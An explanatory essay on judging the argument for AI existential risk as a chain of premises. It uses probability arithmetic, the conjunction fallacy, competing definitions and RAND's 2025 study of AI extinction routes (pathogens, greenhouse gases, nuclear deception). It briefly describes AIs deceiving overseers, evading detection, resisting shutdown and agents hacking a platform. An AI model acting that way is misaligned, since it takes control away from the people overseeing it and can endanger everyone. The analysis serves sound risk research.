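# The Case for AI Existential Risk as a Chain of Assumptions, and How to Assess It

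## The objection and the arithmetic behind it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the usual argument to I. J. Good in 1965 and Nick Bostrom in 2014, and describes it as a chain with three links. In this argument, machines improve themselves faster and faster (an "intelligence explosion"), become far more capable than people (superintelligence), and pursue aims their makers did not intend, with lethal results (misalignment).

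Critics often object that the case for AI existential risk strings together many speculative assumptions, so that even if each is plausible, the whole is improbable. Part of this objection is arithmetic that anyone can check. Here, a premise is a claim that an argument needs for its conclusion to follow, and a chain is a set of premises that must all hold for the catastrophe to happen by one particular route.

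### The complaint, from Pinker and Mueller

In a 2023 email exchange with the political writer Richard Hanania, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions, then add "one dubious assumption after another" until they have left experience and plausibility behind. This reasoning, he wrote, "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". He added that it works only by ignoring the countless practical nuisances of the human and physical world, which nobody can foresee and which tend to wreck grand plans. Hanania published the emails in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the harshest part in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, with the blogger's comment that their own view was not far off.

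The dispute reached a wide public in autumn 2026 because two events had already put AI in the news. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how alarm built after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, then reached a tipping point when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. Mowshowitz also quotes the pollster David Shor's finding that AI's salience with voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. On 20 September Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, lost patience with Pinker's social-media posts and challenged him to a public debate.

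In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, saying that debates with an audience vote reward zingers. He stood by his claim that most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material. He argued first that any real intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Doomers, he said, instead treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. According to *哈佛大学心理学家* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of coverage by The Decoder, he also argued that the scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and admitted that he had underestimated language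 models. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints.

In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He opened with the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, and gave Alexander's probability that AI wipes out humanity as between one in five and one in three. People in the technology world call this kind of estimate p(doom), and Singal remarks in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that everyone there has a different one.

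Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech who has studied information technology for four decades, objects to particular links in the chain. His article *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025. According to a Georgia Tech news release from January 2026, Mueller holds that nobody agrees on what artificial general intelligence is, that more computing power will not by itself make a machine autonomous, and that an AI working against people would need robots, a power supply and infrastructure that a data centre does not have. The laws of physics also limit how large a machine can be and how much it can compute.

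One of Mueller's examples shows where he disagrees with the worriers. An AI system playing a boat-racing video game learned to circle the course because that scored more points than winning the race. Mueller calls this a glitch in the reward structure, which programmers can fix. A worrier would call it misalignment, because the program pursued an aim that nobody had intended. Both sides can therefore accept the link "AI systems sometimes pursue unintended aims". Mueller denies a later link, that people would be unable to correct the system. The boat example is weak evidence for or against that link, because the program had no means of resisting correction.

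The objection from physics is weaker than it seems, because the argument for existential risk doesn't require the all-powerful machine that physical limits rule out. Georgia Tech's summary does describe the feared system as all-powerful, but the argument only requires one capable enough to defeat human opposition. A human brain runs on about twenty watts, so physics sets no obvious ceiling at the human level. Nor does the argument require the omniscient machine in Pinker's letter. Assuming a less capable machine makes that premise easier to believe, but it may require stronger assumptions elsewhere in the argument, since a very clever machine would find it harder to defeat human opposition than an omniscient one would.

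### Alexander's reply and the premises missing from it

Alexander answered Pinker's September letter on his blog. He responded to the argument about intelligence by saying that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point their intelligence will pass the human level. "My argument requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this," he wrote.

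Alexander had evidence for the trend. In 2022 Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that larger models would stop making elementary mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two on a table, but GPT-4 did that sum easily. Alexander also cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI systems' benchmark scores, so a model that is better at translation tends to be better at software engineering too. Psychologists have found similar general factors in rats and primates. He granted that progress will eventually level off, but saw no good reason to expect that to happen just short of human ability. He also recalled a 2017 spoof paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person.

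This is a decent answer to the claim that "more intelligent than a human" is a confused idea, because a system can be uneven and still eventually be better than people even at its weakest subjects. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's remark about observation and experiment, because high test scores don't show how fast a system could learn things that nobody has yet measured.

Continued growth in ability, however, leads only to machines that are smarter than people. Several more things have to be true before humanity is dead or permanently out of power, and Alexander does not state them in this passage. People have to build such systems and let them act with real resources. The systems' aims have to conflict with human survival or human control, and developers have to miss the conflict or fail to correct it in time. The systems then have to overcome both deliberate opposition and the practical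 obstacles Pinker has in mind, and humanity's loss has to be permanent.

Alexander was answering a point about intelligence, so it would be unfair to read his sentence as a full statement of his case. That reading is also inconsistent with his own estimates. Suppose he puts continued growth past the human level at 95%, since he writes without hedging that it will come at some point. He puts catastrophe at between 20% and 33%. If catastrophe requires that growth, he must give everything else it requires a combined probability of between 21% and 35%. Most of his doubt is therefore about premises that the passage leaves out.

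### Multiplying the premises

The rule for combining premises is the chain rule. For three premises A, B and C it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here "P(B given A)" is a conditional probability, the probability of B assuming A is true. The calculation starts with the probability of A, multiplies it by P(B given A), then multiplies the result by the probability of C given both A and B. A longer argument adds more factors. Since no factor exceeds 1, the product can't exceed the probability of the least likely premise. If a critic can show that one premise has a 2% chance of being true, the whole chain has at most a 2% chance, however likely the other premises are.

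If each of five premises has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Probability of each premise, given the earlier ones | 3 premises | 5 premises | 10 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
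| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

Pinker's word "exponentiates" is close to literally correct. If every step has the same probability, the probability of the whole chain shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. People who accept ten plausible steps in a row may not notice that they have agreed to something with a one-in-ten chance of being true.

Multiplying the probabilities of several plausible premises lowers the estimated risk, but it makes the risk negligible only if the premises are very numerous or much less than plausible. Five premises at 80% each give 33%, the top of Alexander's range, and five at about 72% give 20%, the bottom. A reader who finds each of five steps fairly plausible therefore ends up close to Alexander's own estimate, and he also thinks humanity will more likely survive than not. To bring the result down to 1%, each of the five premises would need a probability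 of about 40%. With ten premises, each would need about 63%.

It also matters that each probability in the formula is conditional on the earlier premises. Suppose A is "AI systems become more capable than people" and B is "people give AI systems control over important institutions". Somebody might give each a probability of 50% and multiply to get 25%. But people would be far more tempted to put a system in charge if it outperformed them, so B might have a probability of 90% given A, which would make the joint probability 45%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people worried about AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by splitting it into stages and giving each too low a probability. An earlier premise can also make a later one less likely, as A would if more capable systems turned out to be better at helping people supervise AI.

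### Why the product is a floor

Suppose the multiplication has been done properly and the answer is small. It still doesn't follow that the conclusion is improbable.

If all the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion must be true, but the conclusion can still be true when a premise is false. Suppose a traveller argues that she will miss her flight because the motorway will be jammed, the jam will last until noon, and there is no other road to the airport. There may be a 10% chance that all three claims are true, but she could also miss the flight by oversleeping or forgetting her passport. If she has a 30% chance of missing it when at least one of the claims is false, her overall chance of missing it is 10% plus 30% of the remaining 90%, or 37%.

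In general:

P(conclusion) = P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(conclusion given that some premise is false)

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives only the first term. The second term can't be negative, so the joint probability of the premises is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion.

An AI catastrophe could also happen if the chain fails, and the chance of that can greatly change the total risk. Five premises at 50% each give the chain a probability of about 3%. If the chance of catastrophe when the chain fails is one in a thousand, the total stays at about 3%. If it is one in ten, the total is about 13%, and most of the risk comes from scenarios the argument doesn't cover.

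A critic can put an upper limit on the probability of AI catastrophe by choosing premises that every route to it needs, since a catastrophe can't be more probable than a condition it requires. "AI systems become powerful enough to threaten humanity" is close to being such a premise. The intelligence explosion in El Louadi's chain is a poorer target, because in Alexander's version AI passes the human level through a series of GPT models, without an explosion. Completely refuting the explosion would lower the probability of El Louadi's route but not of Alexander's.

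### Linda, and the pull of detail

The best-known evidence on why people might overrate a long chain comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. They gave participants a short description of an invented woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

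Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be the more probable one. Yet about 85% of the 88 undergraduates in the first test ranked it higher. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the list of eight had hidden the relation between the two statements, so they asked 142 other students to choose the more probable of just those two. Again 85% chose the feminist bank teller. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But when Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of another group still made the mistake, so ambiguity probably explains only part of the result. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy, because a conjunction is a claim that several things are all true.

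Another experiment in the same paper is closer to AI forecasting. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations in that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. Adding a cause made the suspension easier to imagine, and the forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

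The ending of *AI 2027* has the same structure. In mid-2030 an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable, so a reader who is more frightened because of the spray and the drones has made the same mistake people make in the Linda problem. The argument for existential risk needs none of these details.

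Readers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an AI catastrophe is improbable because one detailed story about it is. Pinker may well be right that the paperclip maximiser is preposterous, but that story depends on very specific details, such as the paperclips and the single-minded machine. An existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way must be at least as probable as the paperclip version, and could be much more probable, just as Linda is more likely to be a bank teller of any kind than a feminist one.

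### Too many premises, or too speculative?

Pinker's phrase "one dubious assumption after another" contains two complaints, that the argument relies on many assumptions and that those assumptions are dubious. People who repeat the objection tend to conflate the two, but an argument can have either fault without the other.

The number of premises doesn't determine how likely they are to all be true. Twenty premises at 99.5% each have a joint probability of about 90%. Engineers have landed probes on Mars several times, though each landing depends on a very long list of components working, because they had tested the components. "Aliens will conquer the Earth next year" is a single assumption, but it is very unlikely to be true. Finding out whether an argument for AI risk has too many premises requires writing it down, removing whatever the conclusion doesn't need, checking how far the remaining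 premises depend on each other, and asking what happens if one of them fails, all of which can be done without knowing much about AI.

Whether the premises are speculative is a question about evidence. The phrase "exponentiating ignorance" needs some care here, because ignorance about a claim is different from a low probability. Suppose nobody can say whether each of five premises has a probability of 50% or 90%. The probability of the whole chain could then be anywhere between 3% and 59%. Reporting only the low end assumes knowledge that the critic says nobody has.

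Much of the disagreement among Pinker, Mueller and Alexander is over questions of evidence like these, such as whether programmers can correct a capable system that has gone wrong and whether ability will keep growing past the human level. Mueller's doubts about runaway machines would have the same force if the argument had only one premise.

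## Deciding what counts as an existential risk

Estimating the probability of the whole chain requires first defining the outcome it ends in. Suppose an analyst gives AI a 3% chance of killing everyone this century, a further 7% chance of permanently ruling people who stay alive, and a further 10% chance of killing a billion or more people in a disaster from which civilisation recovers. Her estimate of extinction risk is 3%. If permanent AI rule would ruin humanity's prospects, her estimate of existential risk is 10%. Her estimate for an "AI catastrophe", as newspapers use the term, is 20%. A sceptic who quotes the 3% and a worrier who quotes the 20% may disagree only about how to define the risk.

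### Definitions from Bostrom, Ord and Congress

A 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom started most of the academic work on existential risk, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Homeland Security. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He reserved "existential" for an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This excludes a thinning ozone layer, which affects everyone but can be endured, and a genocide, which destroys its victims but is local. His examples of outcomes that would curtail life's potential included a misguided world government and a badly programmed superintelligence.

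*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Bostrom's later definition, from 2013, which refers to "premature" extinction and the destruction of life's potential for "desirable future development". Because of the word "desirable", a civilisation could grow for a million years and still count as an existential catastrophe if nothing in it was worth having. Anyone who applies this definition therefore has to judge what is valuable as well as forecast what will happen.

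In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's definition referred to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "humanity", and the difference matters for AI. Thriving machines built on Earth might count as Earth-originating intelligent life, so under Bostrom's definition people can argue about whether it would be a catastrophe if such machines replaced us. Ord's wording leaves much less room for that argument.

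The US Congress adopted a narrower definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Under that definition, a permanent machine dictatorship over eight billion people would not be an existential catastrophe. Researchers also differ on what counts as extinction. Willis and colleagues note that some consider humanity extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

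Extinction counts as an existential risk under all of these definitions. Unrecoverable collapse counts for Bostrom and Ord but not for Congress. Ord's example is an environment so damaged that the survivors can never rebuild. Disempowerment, humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future, counts for Bostrom and Ord if it destroys what humanity could have become. It usually would, but an AI government that let people flourish would be a hard case, because people who value self-rule for its own sake would judge it differently from people who care mainly about welfare.

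A disaster that kills billions and then ends is not existential under any of these definitions. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible. A paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction defined a global catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, a threshold the 1918 influenza pandemic easily passed. Ten per cent of today's population is about 800 million people, eighty times the UN paper's figure, so the meaning of "catastrophic" varies even more than that of "existential".

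Arguments that treat disempowerment or collapse as an existential risk need an extra premise, that the outcome would be permanent. Extinction is permanent by definition, but a conquered people might regain power, and the survivors of a collapse might rebuild. Willis and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell in advance whether a collapse would be permanent, and Grey and Segerie cite research that puts the probability of an unrecoverable one extremely low. The disempowerment argument is easier to make in another respect, because it doesn't require something to reach the last few thousand people on remote islands, as the extinction argument does.

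The definition also needs a deadline. Congress asked about the next 30 years, many forecasters use 2100, and some people give a p(doom) with no deadline. The claim is about future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

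### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, which is closer to what most people picture, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or ruins its prospects. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-driven harms weaken society until some further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

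She describes the accumulative process with ideas from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance, such as a faulty model, spreads to whatever depends on that model. Feedback makes the disturbance larger, as when one AI system builds on another's errors. Eventually the whole network passes a threshold and changes state abruptly, as glass shatters under growing pressure.

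Her scenario is set in 2040. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made public argument almost impossible. Attackers hijack household devices and use them against power grids, private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and governments watch everybody. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones have not appeared in large numbers. Society could survive any one of these problems, but each leaves it less able to withstand the next.

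Kasirzadeh wants this hypothesis to connect two camps that tend to ignore each other. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said that the ethical concerns raised by the researcher Timnit Gebru are not as "existentially serious" as his own. If harms accumulate, work on surveillance or disinformation is also work on existential risk. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* similarly compares AI to the uncertain, cascading effects of a nuclear winter rather than the sudden blast of nuclear war. The comparison is a little awkward because a nuclear winter begins with a nuclear war.

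The two hypotheses are also more similar than their names suggest. Kasirzadeh illustrates the decisive view with Ord's remark that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Ord was ruling out counting a set of unrelated misfortunes as one catastrophe. A slow decline that ends in a point of no return still has a decisive moment, and Kasirzadeh's own definition ends with a triggering event. She describes a different route to the same outcome, an irreversible loss.

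The accumulative hypothesis has the least support on irreversibility. Kasirzadeh cites cascades in financial markets and electrical grids, which are good evidence that small faults can spread through connected systems. But trading resumed and engineers restored the power. Someone who accepts every harm in the 2040 scenario still needs a reason to think that people would never rebuild.

### Four standards for using the label

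People who agree on the outcome can still disagree about how much support they need before calling AI an existential risk. They use at least four standards and rarely say which one they mean.

The most lenient test requires only that the outcome be possible. Congress came close to this when it wrote "potential for an outcome" into its definition and asked for an assessment that included scenarios with very low likelihoods. This test is sensible for listing risks to investigate, but it excludes almost nothing when used to decide what counts as an existential risk, since both the paperclip maximiser and an alien invasion pass it.

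Many critics want a mechanism, meaning an account of how AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. People worried about AI often reply that a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. This reply is sound if AI is that much more capable than us and is working against us, but it gives no reason to believe either. Fiction can easily supply a mechanism, as *AI 2027* does with biological weapons, chemical spray and drones.

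A third standard requires the mechanism to survive experts' attempts to refute it. A RAND team defended and applied this standard in 2025. It rules out scenarios that fail on basic quantities, such as the number of warheads in the world, but it also rules out dangers that experts can't yet see. In 1933, twelve years before Hiroshima, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine."

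The last standard is a probability above some threshold. *Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp of Cambridge University and his colleagues, leans toward this standard. It defines an extinction threat as a plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of extinction, but doesn't put a number on "significant". Ord doesn't use a threshold to define existential risk, but he ranks dangers by their probability. A threshold is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows the probability. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", and the forecasts that RAND's 2025 team mentioned ran from 0% to 10%. A person could use that range to argue that AI meets or misses nearly any threshold.

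### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, a scientist who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, explained their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

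The RAND team looked first at nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the team thought AI might cause their use. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people making those decisions, with propaganda that makes a strike seem necessary or with faked technical signals. Or it could take over the weapons systems, most likely through a computer network. Gulf News reports the team's view that strict safeguards rule this out "at present", though that could change if governments bring AI into the process.

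Vermeer's team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The team concluded that people would probably survive even if the safeguards failed completely and an AI launched all of the 12,000 or so warheads that nine countries own. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all the usable farmland. If the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

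Pathogens seemed a more plausible cause of extinction. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer reckons that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, a disease would therefore have to kill all but about one person in two million. The team thought, however, that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly.

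The AI would have to acquire or design the pathogens, produce them, turn them into weapons and release them, using either human helpers or capable robots. Communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so the AI would then have to hunt them down. It would have to do this while the people who run its power stations and data centres were dying. The team could not rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely.

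The third route was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale, hide the production and its effects from international monitoring, and intend the result, since nobody could make that much by accident. The team called this "a true extinction threat" that could falsify its hypothesis, but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

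From the three routes the team drew four things that any AI would need in order to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The team also noted that an attacker could combine routes. A pathogen would not need to be so lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres, and a small number of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

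For a sceptic, the nuclear finding is the most useful part of this work because it tests a popular story against physical quantities, and the story fails. The rest is less comforting. A single scenario would refute the team's hypothesis, so finding none among three routes would not confirm it. The team did find one route that would physically work and another that it couldn't exclude, and the hypothesis stands mainly because it includes the word "conclusively".

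RAND's requirement that the AI must intend extinction includes cases where extinction is a means to another goal. Worriers mostly argue from instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final aims would find the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources and preventing shutdown. Their argument mostly doesn't involve a machine that hates people. An AI that decided to remove humanity because humanity was in its way would meet RAND's requirement, but one that destroyed people's living conditions as a side effect would not. RAND found no such side effect from nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases large enough to cause extinction, but worriers can point out that a far more capable system might have other projects.

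### Extinction and loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a public-awareness group, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It complained that RAND had given no reason why a future AI would use only three methods, and that the RAND team was trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than itself. Its more important objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argued that an AI that had taken control by forcing a similar surrender could cause extinction later, whenever and however it chose.

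This works as an argument that taking control doesn't require killing everyone. The Dutch example is weaker than it seems, though. A German army had already invaded, so the bombing was only part of what forced the surrender. The occupation also ended after five years, when Allied armies defeated Germany. The example therefore supports the claim that a population may give up after few deaths, but it is evidence against the claim that lost control can't be regained. An AI would have to defeat every country to leave no outside allies who could come to the rescue. The Observatory admits that all this is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

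A commenter objected that the reply had changed the question, since RAND had chosen to study extinction and never claimed to study anything else. That is fair to Vermeer's team, but the study's narrow scope is also a reason not to cite it as evidence that AI poses no *existential* risk in Ord's sense. The team tested whether an AI could kill everyone, but not whether it could take permanent control of people, which wouldn't require a pathogen that reaches remote islands.

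Other people at RAND have used the broader outcome. The 2024 assessment by Willis and colleagues listed human disempowerment among the potential consequences of AI. At a RAND panel described in The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet*, Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra did not consider AI an irreversible threat at present, and Kalra pointed to humanity's long record of resilience. Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought that AI did threaten humanity's future, and added that extinction is not the only catastrophe that matters. The panellists disagreed partly because they judged AI's danger differently and partly because they had different outcomes in mind.

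### Nuclear winter and extreme warming under the same standards

People often treat nuclear war as the standard example of an existential risk. In one statement, hundreds of AI researchers asked governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. So it is reasonable to ask whether nuclear war would pass the tests that critics set for AI.

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled this in *Nature Food* in 2022. They simulated how different amounts of soot would affect the climate, used the results to model crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed if international food trade stopped. They estimated that a war between India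 and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion.

Some researchers dispute the soot estimates. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller exchange between India and Pakistan in 2018 and found that far less soot would rise high enough to cause a lasting winter. But even under the larger of Xia and Robock's estimates, well over a billion people would survive, and Australia and New Zealand would be among the countries best able to feed themselves. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither the war nor the winter would be likely to kill everyone. After a reader challenged this, the author limited the claim to present arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads during the Cold War and could build that many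 again.

RAND publications describe the risk of human extinction from nuclear war differently. In 2024, Willis and colleagues wrote that severe ecological damage from a nuclear war "could result in human extinction". A year later, Vermeer's team judged that it most likely would not. The two statements are compatible, since one is about what could happen and the other about what probably would. But someone who read only the first would have a very different idea of whether nuclear war is an existential risk from someone who read only the second.

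Climate change fits the label even less well, although politicians apply it freely, as Lloyd Austin did when he was US defence secretary. Willis and colleagues describe two degrees of warming as catastrophic in particular regions but not globally, and they reserve "potentially catastrophic" for warming above four degrees, which they consider very unlikely. Vermeer's team found that ordinary warming from carbon dioxide, even if an AI accelerated it, would not cause extinction, because people would move to wherever remained habitable, as far as the poles if necessary.

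In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists had neglected the worst cases. They called for research into mass death, collapse and extinction, but did not claim to have shown that climate change would cause them. In ScienceBlog's *Climate change potential to end humanity dangerously underexplored*, Kemp says that even modest warming could become catastrophic because, besides heat and storms, it could lead to financial crises, wars and new diseases. These could stop humanity from recovering from another disaster, such as a nuclear war. He adds that climate change has played a part in every mass extinction. This is an accumulative route like the one Kasirzadeh describes for AI. Both arguments give more reasons to expect the harms to spread than to expect that humanity would never recover.

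Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic climate risks. They thought climate science already gave too much attention to implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that lower emissions don't guarantee lower warming, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost could release more greenhouse gas. The dispute is mostly about how hot the planet could get, and neither side produced a detailed account of how warming would kill the last survivors.

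In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, the same from climate change, and about 1 in 10 from AI whose aims conflict with ours. These are his considered guesses, and they cover unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

| Standard | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
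| Someone has described a mechanism | For billions of deaths, yes; for the last survivors, hardly | Knock-on crises that prevent recovery | Engineered pathogens; potent greenhouse gases |
| The mechanism for extinction survived RAND's 2025 test | No | No, for carbon dioxide | Undecided for pathogens; the gases would work, but AI's part is unclear |
| Ord's probability of existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

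If AI doesn't count as an existential risk because nobody has a tested account of how it would kill everyone, then nuclear war and climate change don't count either, a conclusion some critics would gladly accept. If nuclear war counts because extinction is at least conceivable, then AI counts too. On Ord's estimates, only AI would meet a probability threshold of 1 in 100, and all three would meet one of 1 in 1,000, but a sceptic who accepted his other estimates and put AI at 1 in 10,000 would rank AI below the other two.

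The comparison with nuclear war gives little support to people who worry about AI either. Nuclear war doesn't count as an existential risk only because extinction is such an extreme outcome. Scientists have estimated in detail how it would kill billions of people, from the soot in the atmosphere to the failed harvests. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, and using the same term for both risks doesn't provide one.

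### Whether the word hides the probability

Some critics object to the word "existential" because, they say, it leads listeners to accept the size of a disaster in place of evidence and stop asking how likely it is. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on extreme risks, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are science fiction and that AI companies like them because they help with recruitment.

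Kasirzadeh's discussion of the word "risk" helps explain how this could happen. She notes that people use it for an unwanted event that may occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, or its probability multiplied by the harm. "AI is an existential risk" may be true in the first sense if the event is merely possible, but a listener may take it in the third sense, as a claim that the event is fairly likely.

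Multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake makes the problem worse. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, fewer than many ordinary dangers cause. If the count also includes 100 trillion people who might otherwise have lived in the future, the same chance amounts to about 100 million expected lost lives. With enough future people included, any probability above zero can outweigh every other problem, and then it hardly matters whether the one-in-a-million estimate is based on evidence or made up.

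Defenders of the word "existential" can answer that it is meant to describe the damage, not the odds. A doctor who calls rabies fatal isn't saying that the patient will catch it. Irreversibility is also a reason to treat these disasters as a separate category. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, so prevention has to come first. Some researchers conclude that even low-probability cases deserve attention.

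This is a good defence of having the word, but a speaker who uses it in an argument about money or laws should still give a probability. Calling something an existential risk also doesn't settle what to do about it. After his study, Vermeer thought it "not absurd" that AI could kill everyone, but he still opposed halting its development because people would lose large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain disaster. He preferred measures that would be useful anyway, such as fewer nuclear weapons, controls on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic monitoring, and AI safety research.

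In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* went further and ranked more urgent harms from AI above existential ones. It did so partly because it judged that language models had stopped improving quickly, but they have improved quickly since then. The ranking could still be right, but its defenders now need another reason to think the existential danger is remote.

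## Writing the argument out and counting its premises

Once an analyst has chosen an outcome and a deadline, she can write the argument for it as a numbered list of premises followed by a conclusion. Few people present arguments this way, so most of the work is finding the premises they left out. She writes the conclusion as exactly as she can and lists above it every reason the speaker gives. If somebody could accept all those reasons and still reject the conclusion without contradicting himself, a premise is missing.

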